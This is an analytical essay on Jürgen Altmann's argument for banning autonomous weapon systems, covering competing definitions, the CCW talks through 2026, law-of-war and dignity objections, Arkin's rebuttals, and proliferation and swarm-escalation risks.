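# Jürgen Altmann's case for banning autonomous weapons and his replies to critics

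## How Altmann defines autonomous weapons and assesses new ones

Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist and peace researcher retired from TU Dortmund, argues that states should prohibit autonomous weapon systems before their armed forces deploy them. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system (AWS) selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. With the armed drones that the United States has flown since 2001, by contrast, a person watches live video, picks a target and orders the attack over a communication link. Altmann accepts that armies would gain from leaving those decisions to software, but he thinks the damage to the law of war and to international security would outweigh the gain. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework that decides by consensus, but have not agreed on a ban.

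Altmann has worked on the technical side of disarmament since 1985, studying automatic sensors for checking compliance with disarmament and peace agreements as well as new military technology, according to HIIG's *ReferentInnen* (2019), a speakers' list from a Berlin research institute. In *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, a 2010 interview, he recalled that he first looked into military robots, mostly small or very small ones, during a study of microsystems in 2000 and 2001. A wider study of military nanotechnology followed. Prominent among its recommendations were limits on "uninhabited vehicles", his term for drones and other vehicles, on land, at sea, in the air or in space, with no human operator on board.

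In September 2009 Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosophers Rob Sparrow and Peter Asaro. By his account, they worried about how fast countries were arming uninhabited vehicles, about the civilians dying in American and British remote-control attacks in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and about serious talk of letting computers decide whom to kill. Their founding statement called for a discussion of arms control. Its list of proposals included a ban on armed autonomous systems, limits on the range and armament of remotely controlled systems, and bans on arming uninhabited systems with nuclear weapons and on robot weapons in space.

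### Who decides on an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war, requires discrimination and proportionality in attacks. Discrimination is the duty to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. With a remotely controlled weapon, a human operator can make both judgements at the time of the attack, even if the video is poor. With an autonomous weapon system (AWS), either software makes them during the attack or people have made them beforehand, when writing the program and choosing where to send the weapon.

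Military writers describe the same difference using a four-step loop that a fighter repeats: observe, orient, decide, act. A human "in the loop" commands each attack. A human "on the loop" watches a weapon that attacks on its own, and may be able to stop it. The human is "out of the loop" if nobody supervises the weapon or can influence it. Altmann follows American usage in counting the supervised weapon as autonomous, since it will attack unless somebody steps in.

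### Assessing a weapon before it exists

Altmann's method predates his interest in AWS. It serves preventive arms control, in which states agree to limit a military technology before anyone deploys it. These limits often cover development and testing. Precedents include the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which prohibit development as well as possession, and the nuclear test-ban treaties, which restrict testing.

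The assessor estimates what a technology will be able to do, and when, and checks the result against three groups of criteria. The first covers arms control and law, namely whether the weapon would undermine existing or planned treaties, endanger IHL, or help deliver weapons of mass destruction. The second covers military stability between potential adversaries, arms races and proliferation. The third covers effects on people, the environment and society, including in peacetime, when criminals or terrorists might get hold of the weapon. Altmann considers a danger in any one of these areas enough reason to start thinking about limits and how to verify them. A project that the German Foundation for Peace Research granted him in 2009 followed this order closely. It was to survey existing systems, describe those expected over the next twenty years, assess them, and then analyse limits and verification.

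The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe illustrates the treaty criterion. It limits each side's combat aircraft, and its negotiators wrote the definition to apply with or without a crew. Read literally, the definition also covers a very small armed drone, so a state that introduced one would have to give up a full-sized aircraft. Altmann doubts that any state would accept this and expects states to argue that small drones are a new category. A weapon that doesn't clearly fit a treaty's categories can gradually weaken the treaty even if no state openly violates it.

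Altmann considers military advantage only after applying his criteria, when he weighs the short-term advantages that planners envision against the probable long-term consequences for national and international security. He has no common unit for comparing the two, so the result is a judgement. In 2013 he judged that most of the dangers from armed uninhabited vehicles seemed more important than the benefit to any one country's forces. He openly bases this judgement on the UN Charter's prohibition of force between states, the goal of disarmament, and IHL. He also starts from the security dilemma, in which each state arms for its own safety and thereby makes the others less safe. Someone who thought that a major war was likely anyway, and that defeat would be worse than an arms race, could apply the same criteria and reach a different conclusion.

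### What armies would gain

Altmann acknowledges that purely military arguments favor AWS. Remote control already keeps soldiers away from the place where they apply force and lets operators work in shifts. A vehicle with nobody inside can also be smaller, and can turn more tightly than a human body would tolerate.

Autonomy would add to this. A weapon without a permanent communication link is harder to detect, and an enemy has no link to jam. It also reacts faster, because a signal can take a few seconds to travel to a distant control station and back. In a fast fight at short range, that delay may decide whether a force uses its weapons or loses them. Armies would also need fewer operators and could attack with swarms too large for people to steer each weapon individually. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones.

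Some of these gains are smaller than they look. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, note that relayed line-of-sight links can already carry commands without necessarily giving away a drone's position. Altmann also lists military drawbacks: less predictable events in combat, less control over them, and the chance that an enemy hacks or hijacks the weapon. Neither author disputes the advantage of speed, but their main worry is that it could let two automated forces escalate a crisis before anyone understood it.

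### Defining the weapon by what it does

A ban on autonomous weapons needs a definition of them, and a long-standing objection is that the term is too vague to define. Disagreement among diplomats gives this objection some support. In October 2025, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed the definition among the key disagreements in the CCW talks.

Altmann defines an autonomous weapon by its function. His 2013 definition starts with an uninhabited vehicle, which is armed if it carries a weapon or acts as one, and autonomous if it can select and attack targets with no human decision beyond a general authorisation. He admitted that questions about borderline cases would remain, such as when a ballistic projectile becomes a guided vehicle, or how much implanted hardware makes an animal count as a vehicle.

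The US Defense Department had used nearly the same test in a 2012 directive. Under that directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it "can select and engage targets" without anyone stepping in again. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an article from the US Air Force's university, calls this the most commonly cited definition by any state. The International Committee of the Red Cross refers to autonomy in a weapon's "critical functions", meaning selecting a target (including searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it (including damaging or destroying it).

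None of these definitions depends on how intelligent the machine is. The British and German governments' definitions do, and Altmann examined their wording in detail in 2019. The British defence ministry's 2017 doctrine separated "automated" from "autonomous" systems. An automated system responds to its sensors by following predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Altmann doubts that the output of automated systems can be predicted, because complex software, a changed environment or an enemy's unforeseen move can all produce results that did not appear in testing. His larger complaint is that the doctrine demands so much of an autonomous system that the ministry could truthfully report that Britain had no such weapons and did not intend to develop any. A reader would then conclude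 that there was no urgency and nothing wrong with "automated" weapons.

Germany's wording troubled Altmann more. A draft definition from its defence ministry in 2014 and a statement by its CCW delegation in 2018 covered only weapons designed primarily to harm human beings, which exempts every system meant to attack tanks, ships or radars. Both texts also required complete independence from human interaction or control, and Altmann pointed out that a person who merely switches the weapon on might count as involved. The weapon also had to be able to learn and, in the 2018 statement, to "develop self-awareness". Weapons that meet such conditions are decades away. The systems Altmann feared had none of these abilities, and he thought in 2019 that armies could field them within five to ten years. In the same period, Germany's foreign minister was asking the UN General Assembly to support a ban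 on fully autonomous weapons "before it is too late".

The British distinction has some merit. A learning system can surprise its makers in ways that a fixed program cannot, which may justify stricter rules for it. But this does not show that a fixed program choosing its own targets needs no rules, and preventive arms control is of little use if no weapon meets the definition until long after the dangerous ones are in service.

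### One drone under six definitions

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering drone that searches for enemy radars, flies into one and explodes. Whether it is autonomous depends on whose definition one uses.

| Definition | Autonomous? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altmann, 2013 | Yes | After launch it finds and attacks a radar with no further human decision |
| US Defense Department, 2012 | Yes, on the plain reading | It selects and engages after activation |
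| Red Cross | Yes | Both critical functions run without a human |
| British defence ministry, 2017 | No | It follows preset rules and understands no one's intent |
| German defence ministry, 2014 | No | It attacks objects and does not learn |
| German CCW delegation, 2018 | No | The same, and it has no self-awareness |

The American "yes" is qualified because the same directive also defines "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. Altmann objected that the directive doesn't specify how the operator should select them. If "any radar in this valley" counts as a selected group, the Harpy would no longer count as autonomous, even with the same hardware and software.

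Altmann's own use of the word is not quite consistent either. In 2019 he listed the Harpy among the precursors of AWS and wrote that AWS proper did not yet exist, but the Harpy seems to meet the functional test he recommends. The most likely explanation is that he was thinking of weapons that can tell many kinds of target apart, while the Harpy needs to recognise only one. That is a difference in sophistication, and he criticises the British and German texts for using that sort of test.

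### Automatic, autonomous and the space between

Altmann also relies on a distinction between automatic and autonomous systems, which causes problems. Some ship and air defences have a mode in which radar detects an incoming missile and a gun fires at it without a human order. People usually call these systems "automatic". As Altmann and Sauer describe them, they are stationary or fixed on ships or trailers, fire at inanimate targets, and repeat pre-programmed actions in a fairly controlled setting. Autonomous systems would operate for longer, in open and changing surroundings, against many sorts of target, including people. Altmann and Sauer concede that many systems fall into a "considerable grey area" between the two, but they keep the contrast as "a helpful mental exercise". Their example of a system in the grey area is a defensive one that automatically fires back at the source of incoming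 fire, which also blurs the line between defence and attack.

The concession probably doesn't undermine the definition, because the functional test doesn't use the contrast. The definition can be fairly clear because it is broad. A ship's gun in automatic mode selects and engages targets, so it meets the American definition whatever people call it. Even a landmine, which Altmann calls a very primitive example of a weapon that attacks on its own, comes close to meeting it.

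The drawback is that a ban must then make exceptions for the close-range defences that Altmann is willing to tolerate, and it is again unclear how simple target recognition must be, or how short the range, for a weapon to qualify. Treaties have settled comparable questions with numbers that inspectors can check. Under the European conventional forces treaty, a battle tank weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and has a gun of at least 75 mm. Altmann's reply answers the charge that nobody can say what an AWS is, but autonomy has no such measurable quantity, so negotiators would still find the exceptions hard to draft.

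Altmann's treatment of fixed armed robots has changed. In 2013 he excluded them, including the sentry guns on the border between the two Koreas, arguing that they are not vehicles and pose much smaller problems. In 2019 he called it sensible that the American definition includes them. This may reflect a different subject more than a change of mind, since much of the 2013 proposal was about counting vehicles by category, and fixed guns don't belong in such a count. Whether a weapon can move doesn't matter when the definition depends on who selects and attacks the target.

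### The definitions in 2025 and 2026

Altmann returned to Germany's definition of autonomous weapons in *Thesen zur Anhörung „Die Zukunft der globalen Abrüstungs- und Rüstungskontrollarchitektur“* (Altmann 2023), a paper dated 3 May for the 8 May hearing of the Bundestag's subcommittee on disarmament. He said the government should fit the definition to foreseeable capabilities and threats by removing three conditions: that the weapon is directed against humans, that it can learn, and that it is aware of itself.

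International usage has since moved towards his definition. *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, reports that the United States, the Red Cross and most of the diplomats, scholars and civil society organisations involved now use the functional understanding. The CCW's group of government experts also adopted it. Its draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The verb "identify" had been disputed. The chair restored it after an earlier version had dropped it, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Each extra verb narrows the category a little, since a state can argue that a human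 still performs that function.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a later United Nations meeting, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at nearly 130. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the adoption that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for or its primary function. The group had considered proposals in those terms but had not adopted them. Germany's 2018 formula, which referred to weapons "primarily designed" to harm people, was of that type.

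The chair also addressed the gap Altmann had found in the American category of semi-autonomous weapons. A "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system chooses among them, the characterisation still covers the system. It therefore covers the Harpy, which can hunt for any radar in its search area, but would seem not to cover a weapon that can only attack one identified radar battery.

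The official name still includes the word "lethal". Altmann asked the French ambassador who chaired the first CCW meetings about the word and learned that nobody had intended it to exclude weapons used against equipment. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots still wants it left out of any treaty, because lethality is an effect of a weapon and not one of its characteristics.

It is unclear how far the 2026 text binds anyone. Türkiye stated for the record that it regards the characterisation as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether this is consensus without agreement. In November 2026 the CCW's review conference gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and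 Russian opposition. Britain and Germany both belong to the CCW and could each have blocked the functional text under its consensus rule, but neither did. However, a working characterisation does not oblige them to rewrite their own doctrine.

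## Testing the weapons against the law of war and human dignity

Altmann's legal case against AWS is short. He put it most fully in the 2010 interview, and as a set of premises it runs like this:

1. IHL requires discrimination and proportionality, and the standard for both is human reasoning. A machine that chooses targets would have to assess complex situations in war as well as a capable human commander.
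2. Machines will not reach that level for a long time. In 2010 Altmann thought they would probably fall short for the next "one or two decades".
3. Military and political pressure will lead states to deploy such weapons much earlier.
4. The existing rules would be enough in principle but will not hold in practice. States therefore need an explicit rule that a human being makes every single decision to release a weapon.

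If armies introduced autonomous attack too early, he expected a marked rise in civilian casualties.

One objection to the last step is that a government that ignores the existing rules has no clear reason to obey a new one. Probably the best answer is that the existing rules let each government decide whether its own weapon discriminates well enough, whereas a rule that a human must order every attack leaves less room for dispute.

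The first premise is also open to dispute. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, found that states and experts may read the law in two ways. On one reading, it regulates only effects, so an army may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. On the other, it also requires human beings to make certain evaluations. Only the second reading would exclude a machine that never made a mistake. Altmann's 2010 wording fits the first, since a machine could pass his test by performing as well as a commander.

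### What a machine would have to judge

To meet the requirement of discrimination, a weapon that targets armed men must first be able to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, while moving, from many angles and in changing light. Sparrow (2016), who co-founded ICRAC with Altmann, gives this example in *Robots and respect* and thinks that context makes the problem much harder. In some countries men carry weapons as a matter of honour. Disused tanks stand in playgrounds. A soldier lying still may be waiting in ambush, or he may be unconscious from his wounds and therefore protected by the law.

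Proportionality is even harder to judge, because the number of civilian deaths an attack may knowingly cause depends on what the attack is meant to achieve, whether another weapon or plan would achieve it, and whether the opportunity will come again. Software can count the people in a video image, but it can't find these factors there. Sparrow finds it difficult to imagine a computer judging them without human-level general intelligence.

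Whether autonomous weapons can discriminate reliably depends a lot on the target, though. Submarine warfare involves few civilian objects, and tanks and warships have distinctive shapes and radar signatures. Sparrow writes that for such targets, the claim that autonomous weapons will never discriminate reliably "simply looks false", and that the weapons might even do better than people. Recognising an enemy who has surrendered or can no longer fight would remain difficult. Mistakes can also happen with simple targets. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), Altmann points to the American Patriot missiles that hit friendly forces in the 2003 Iraq war.

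Altmann's second premise is strongest for weapons used against insurgents or infantry in a city. But armies want AWS for fighting roughly equal opponents, because remotely controlled drones already suffice against weak ones, as Altmann (2019) told a Bundestag subcommittee in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*. His premise is weaker for a war between equals, which would include many of the ships, aircraft and tanks that are easiest for machines to recognise.

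### Arkin's case for robots that obey the law

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army partly funded, argues that a robot would not have to be perfect to follow the law of war better than human soldiers do. Soldiers commit crimes because they want revenge for heavy losses, enjoy the power of killing, have unclear orders, or have superiors who want a high body count. Arkin respects soldiers but thinks it unreasonable to expect them to obey the law strictly in conditions "under which no human being was ever designed to function".

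Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), gives several reasons why a robot might follow the law of war better than a human soldier. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, even if it may be destroyed as a result. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. People under stress tend to fit new information to their existing beliefs, which may have led the crew of the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and a robot need not share this habit. It could also have better sensors than a soldier and combine more reports in less time. Robots serving alongside soldiers could report the crimes they recorded, and their presence might deter some.

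Arkin thinks a robot needs only "bounded morality" rather than a complete moral sense. It would have to follow moral standards only in the situations it was designed for, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers. He would use it alongside soldiers in intense wars between states, where it would meet fewer civilians than in a counterinsurgency. In his view, if such robots killed fewer non-combatants than soldiers do, there might even be a moral duty to use them. He compares this possible duty with the position of the campaign group Human Rights Watch on using precision-guided munitions in cities.

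He does not rule out a ban, but he opposes imposing one before researchers know whether the humanitarian gain is achievable. In 2013 he supported the moratorium that Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had called for. In his half of *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a published debate from 2015, he again preferred a moratorium until researchers had an answer, and said he was "not averse to a ban" if the gain proved unachievable.

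### Altmann's replies to Arkin

Altmann begins by using Arkin's own words against him. In 2013 Altmann cited Arkin's 2009 book as saying that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed and that "daunting problems" remained. In 2019 he quoted the phrase as "daunting challenges". The 2013 wording is probably accurate, since Schneier's 2008 blog post *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* reproduces the summary of an earlier Arkin report, which has the words "daunting problems remaining".

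Arkin openly acknowledges several unsolved problems, including turning treaties and battlefield ethics into something a machine can use, keeping the machine's behaviour within strict ethical limits, building perception that can discriminate between targets, and making clear who is responsible. Together, these make up most of what a law-abiding robot would need. He concludes that researchers should work on the problems while armies wait.

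Altmann also relies on his ICRAC colleague Noel Sharkey. Arkin's group had designed an "ethical governor", a component that checks each lethal action the robot proposes and blocks it if it breaks the rules. Sharkey objected that this software depended entirely on information from other systems that nobody had built yet, and could not on its own distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". Arkin calls the work "baby-steps" tested in simulation, so the two largely agree about the prototype. Sharkey wrote this in 2012, and computer vision has improved so much since then that his example is now a poor guide to what a weapon could recognise. But better cameras would not address his other complaint, that the software had no way of working out what the law means in a particular situation or what to do when two laws conflict.

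The reply about competition is stronger, because it doesn't depend on pessimism about technology. Even if Arkin's project would eventually succeed, states that watch each other's weapons programmes may not wait for it, and Altmann fears a "slippery slope" towards autonomous attack before anyone has solved the problems. Arkin more or less agrees about the pressure. He calls the use of such weapons inevitable, "perhaps unless outlawed by international law", and doubts that states could enforce a ban, recalling that a pope banned the crossbow in 1139. But the same doubt applies to his moratorium, which he admits is hard to envision. A moratorium also needs somebody to certify that the machines are ready, and the states most eager to deploy them would want to make that decision themselves.

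In a footnote, Altmann criticizes *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011), by Marchant, Allenby and colleagues. Arkin was one of its eleven authors, and Altmann says it repeats arguments from Arkin's book. He finds the article somewhat inconsistent because it accepts that states will deploy lethal autonomous robots yet claims to be open to any solution the international community chooses. He also says that it treats arms-control treaties too generally and misses the European treaty that already covers uninhabited vehicles. He adds that it draws on rules for civilian technology without allowing for two special difficulties of military limits, which conflict with the aim of winning a war and must be inspected without exposing military secrets. The charge of inconsistency is a little harsh, since one can expect a weapon to arrive and still discuss how to stop it. The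 point about secrecy is more serious for anyone who hopes that softer measures, such as codes of conduct, will be enough.

Altmann's remaining reply is that giving a machine the authority to kill is a separate question, however well it performs.

### Better than which human?

Arkin compares the robot with soldiers as they actually behave, while Altmann compares it with a capable commander. A robot that performs better than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier could therefore meet Arkin's standard and still fall well short of Altmann's.

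One of Altmann's own examples shows why Arkin would object. In September 2009, a NATO air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan hit two stolen fuel trucks with people gathered around them. Judging from media accounts, Altmann said, the commanding officer consciously chose to bomb everyone there, although the pilots had offered several times to fly over first and scare people away. Altmann used the case to argue that armed drones would probably have made no difference, but it also shows a human commander failing for reasons that had little to do with missing information. A rule requiring a warning pass before an attack might have saved lives, whether a person or a machine applied it.

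Sparrow rejects Arkin's comparison. He argues that a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants isn't excused by the fact that other soldiers typically kill three. He thinks we can reasonably ask humans to comply perfectly with the rules even though few do, and that only someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths could defend sending in a machine that is certain to break them. This is a real objection to Arkin, but Altmann can't easily use it because he accepted a comparative standard himself in 2010.

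### The 2010 concession and the forecast

Altmann said then that if robots someday "consistently demonstrated better performance than humans", one could argue that IHL and the ethics of war would even demand replacing the humans. This is close to the moral duty Arkin argues for. It also means that the legal argument alone supports a ban only while the machines perform worse than humans.

Altmann also replied that robots or AI at or beyond the human level would raise ethical questions far beyond war and could bring existential dangers, so humanity might rationally decide to prohibit their development altogether. Enforcing such a ban might require replacing national armies with a democratically controlled world authority that holds a monopoly on legitimate force.

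But this reply concerns general intelligence, which Arkin's robots would not need. A machine might outperform soldiers at finding enemy submarines while being useless at everything else. If discrimination and proportionality require human-level intelligence, as Sparrow suspects for most settings, the two questions are linked after all. Even then, a ban on weapons would do little about the same intelligence in civilian hands, which is presumably why Altmann spoke of a general prohibition.

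His forecast of one or two decades ends between 2020 and 2030. He based it on slow progress in AI over the previous fifty years, on the scepticism of roboticists he trusted, and on RoboCup's goal of a humanoid football team that could beat the World Cup winners by the middle of the century. AI has advanced far faster since 2010 than in the fifty years before, so its pace no longer supports his forecast. The football goal was never a good measure, because it tests judgement together with balance on two legs, which a loitering drone does not need.

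Fast general progress still doesn't show that a machine meets his standard. A program may recognise tanks in photographs and reason well about a written case, yet misjudge a wounded man seen through smoke while an enemy tries to fool it. Armies publish little that would let outsiders measure this. *Killed by Robot or Human* (2025) still describes the inability to tell combatants from civilians as a major argument for a complete ban. Its examples include soldiers who are out of action and children climbing on disused tanks. Sparrow used the same kinds of case nine years earlier, so the paper is better evidence about the debate than about current weapons. It also notes that the UN reported the use of AWS in Libya in 2020. If that report is right, deployment came at the very start of Altmann's window, as one would expect from his third premise.

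The human side of the comparison has also changed, because armies now use AI to suggest targets that a person then approves. InDepthNews' *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* observes that an operator with hundreds of such suggestions and a few seconds to approve them has only limited control. That operator does not exercise the judgement of a capable commander either, so a human decision on each attack protects civilians only if the operator has enough time to consider it.

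### What better technology would leave unanswered

Technical improvements could overcome the objection about discrimination, at least for a given kind of target, because testers can measure how often a weapon makes mistakes. Whether they could also overcome the objection about proportionality depends on how one reads the law. A machine whose decisions matched those of good commanders would pass if only effects count, but no improvement would be enough if the law requires human evaluation. Better performance would not remove the competitive pressure on states, and Altmann thinks that even a robot that complied with the law could destabilise a crisis.

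The case on accountability for unlawful killings is mixed. Arkin argues that because a robot is not a moral agent, it is like any other weapon, and a human must always bear responsibility, whether a scientist, industrialist, policymaker, commander or soldier. *Humanity in War* also points out that somebody has to activate even a fully autonomous system. But identifying a human who was involved doesn't settle whether that person is guilty of anything. If a commander launches a properly tested weapon that unexpectedly kills a family, the commander didn't choose the target and may not have been careless, and the programmers never intended the attack.

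Sparrow has argued elsewhere that autonomous weapons risk a "responsibility gap", though he now suspects that the argument depends on a richer kind of machine autonomy than many planned weapons will have. Boulanin and colleagues leave open whether responsibility rests with one person or several, but conclude that weapons can be used lawfully only if their effects can be traced to the people responsible. More reliable machines would make failures rarer, and good records would show what had happened, but legislators should decide in advance who must answer for a failure.

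### Human dignity

Altmann says very little about the objection that machines should not have the authority to kill, though it seems to be the one that technology is least able to answer. In 2010 he referred readers to the other interviews in the same volume, whose contributors included Peter Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow. In 2013 he called it a "fundamental question" in a single sentence, with a footnote citing Sparrow on the need for an interpersonal relation between attacker and victim. In the abstract of his 2019 paper he asks whether it would be ethical to let a machine take a human life, but he doesn't return to the question when he assesses the weapons. He cites Heyns there only for the call for a moratorium, and he doesn't mention the issue in his statement to the Bundestag that year. He seems to think the question is important but that it is for others to work on.

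Those other people do supply an argument. Asaro holds that nobody can legitimately delegate the authority to start using lethal force to an automated process. Heyns (2017) writes of "death by algorithm" and stresses that a robot's autonomy is not comparable to the autonomy that lets human beings act as moral agents. Sparrow goes into the most detail, building on the philosopher Thomas Nagel. One can reconstruct the reasoning in four steps:

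1. Even in war, we owe an enemy respect as a person.
2. Respect requires that whoever kills someone relates to that person as a human being, and recognises what makes them a legitimate target.
3. A machine cannot do this, and when it picks the target no human does it either.
4. So the killing is disrespectful even if the target is lawful and the machine makes no mistake.

The third step is weak. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away almost certainly doesn't know who will die, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If those killings can be compatible with respect, it is hard to see why killings by an AWS that an officer launched could not be. Sparrow raises this objection himself. He answers that what counts as respect depends partly on convention, as it does with the treatment of corpses, and that widespread public revulsion shows that people regard killing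 by robot as treating humans "like vermin". He admits that this makes the case "(much) weaker" than critics of the weapons might prefer, but thinks it is still strong enough to support a treaty.

A 2016 reply in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect*, calls the distinction between AWS and accepted weapons "illusory". It adds that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, but expects fewer civilian deaths if it sends AWS instead, then sending them is consistent with respect. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* similarly finds it unclear that AWS violate dignity more than other weapons do.

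The reply is convincing against the claim that AWS are uniquely disrespectful. A defender of the dignity argument could accept the comparison and also condemn landmines, which many states have banned, but would then have to account for long-range artillery. Appealing to convention avoids that problem, but public feeling can change once people are used to a weapon. Amanda Sharkey (2018) therefore advises opponents of AWS not to rely on dignity alone. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* instead puts dignity first, because new technology is less likely to undermine that argument.

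The dignity argument is also narrower than Altmann's proposed ban. It applies to weapons that kill people, while his ban would also cover a drone that attacks an unoccupied radar. Followed strictly, the argument would lead back towards limiting the definition to weapons used against people, one of the conditions he wants Germany to drop.

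## Testing the weapons against arms races, proliferation and escalation

Altmann would ban even a drone that attacks only unoccupied radars, to protect military stability. The loss of a radar can start a war even if nobody was near it and the drone broke no law. He and Frank Sauer made this argument most fully in their 2017 article, where they describe an arms race that builds up over years and a crisis that could escalate out of control within seconds.

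Both ideas come from the Cold War. In 1985 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called a deployment destabilising if the other side was likely to respond and that response was likely to make the first side deploy even more. It also called weapons destabilising if they would give a state in a crisis more reason to attack, especially before it had time to collect reliable information. Altmann calls this pressure to attack early "crisis instability".

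Missiles with several independently aimed warheads came out of the arms race and increased each side's fear of a first strike. Leaders therefore had reason to launch their own missiles on warning of an attack, in the 10 to 30 minutes before the enemy's warheads arrived.

### Why one deployment would bring others

Altmann and Sauer think that if one leading state deployed AWS, others would very likely follow. A state that already builds remotely controlled armed drones has the airframe, sensors and weapons, so most of what it still needs is software. Software is easy to copy, and spies can steal it over a network. The civilian market supplies much of the rest. For example, the price of the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings fell from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Nuclear weapons require ores, centrifuges and a large state programme, and export controls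 can target all of these.

The pressure to follow a competitor comes from speed. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in March 2016 that his country would let machines make lethal decisions only against things faster than human reactions, such as cyber attacks. But he added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) found some support for this worry in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, and the remotely operated ones had weaknesses that opponents could easily exploit.

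In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) doubted that the best autonomous weapons would spread as easily as a well-known open letter had suggested when it predicted that such weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The Kalashnikov spread because it is simple, cheap and almost unbreakable. An AWS good enough to matter against the United States is complicated, and Leys expected only the most advanced militaries to build one in the near or medium term.

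Altmann and Sauer partly agree, since they too expect crude weapons to be much easier to make. But this leaves a gap between their arguments about proliferation and escalation, because the weapons that spread most easily are probably not the ones that could fight the split-second duels they fear. Those duels would require capable swarms on both sides, so they are a danger mainly for a few pairs of states, such as the United States and China.

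### Counting armed drones

Altmann used armed drones as a guide to how fast autonomous weapons would spread. His figures rise steeply, but they don't all count the same thing.

| Date | States | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2016 | 2 to 10 | States possessing armed drones |
| 2017 | About 28 | Also states with only a development programme or a demonstrator |
| 2019 | About 30 | States that Altmann described as deploying them, whether home-built or imported |
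| 2024 | About 40 | States possessing them; about 30 states produce or develop their own |

The ten states in 2016 were China, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Nigeria, Pakistan, Somalia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Altmann and Sauer took them from a list by New America, an American think tank. By the time their article appeared, New America had widened its criteria and named some 28 countries, so the apparent tripling by 2019 may be partly due to that change. The 2024 figure for possession, from Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024), is easier to compare with the original ten and still shows a fourfold rise in eight years. Altmann expected AWS to spread even faster because armies want them more.

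### Armed groups and terrorists

Hamas, Hezbollah and the Islamic State had all used armed drones by 2017. Altmann thinks such groups could build simple AWS themselves, but advanced ones need a state's money and staff. Armed groups would get the advanced ones through exports or the black market. Limits among states would therefore also reduce what terrorists could obtain.

Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives a reason to doubt how much this would achieve. Someone can use open-source AI and a light onboard processor to turn a camera drone into a lethal autonomous weapon, and once the code exists, there is no practical way to stop it from spreading. Altmann and Sauer themselves write that a "quick and dirty" approach would be enough for terrorists, who may not mind killing indiscriminately. If so, keeping advanced weapons away from them matters less.

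Altmann's reply still has some force on numbers and quality. A group that converts camera drones one by one is less dangerous than a group that can buy thousands of finished weapons. But Russell worries that groups could also repurpose civilian products in very large numbers, and he asks states for anti-proliferation measures to prevent this. Altmann and Sauer's proposed ban would not include such measures, because it prohibits a military practice and deliberately does not restrict the underlying technology.

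### Two swarms at short range

Suppose two hostile states are in a severe crisis, and each has a swarm of armed drones close to the other's. A coordinated attack could destroy either swarm within the flight time of a missile, which is only seconds at that distance. Asking a human for permission could add a few minutes of thought to the communication delay, so each state would have programmed its swarm to evade or shoot back on its own.

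Sunlight then glints off a drone in one swarm, and the other swarm's software mistakes it for a rocket flame. That swarm fires missiles, and the first swarm detects them and, following its own rules, fires back. By the time either commander understands the situation, both sides may have lost aircraft and have sensor records that seem to show the enemy shooting first. A sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could have the same effect. Neither side could have tested how the two swarms would interact, because enemies don't train their swarms together.

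The example is convincing about the first few seconds, if both sides have chosen to let their swarms shoot back. It is less convincing about what follows, because once the swarms have destroyed each other or run out of missiles, people still have to decide whether to send more forces. Altmann and Sauer expect the fighting to grow from a crisis into a war, or from a war into something worse, but they explain this step in less detail. Perhaps other automated forces nearby would react to the same events, or a commander who had just lost a swarm would assume that a larger attack was coming.

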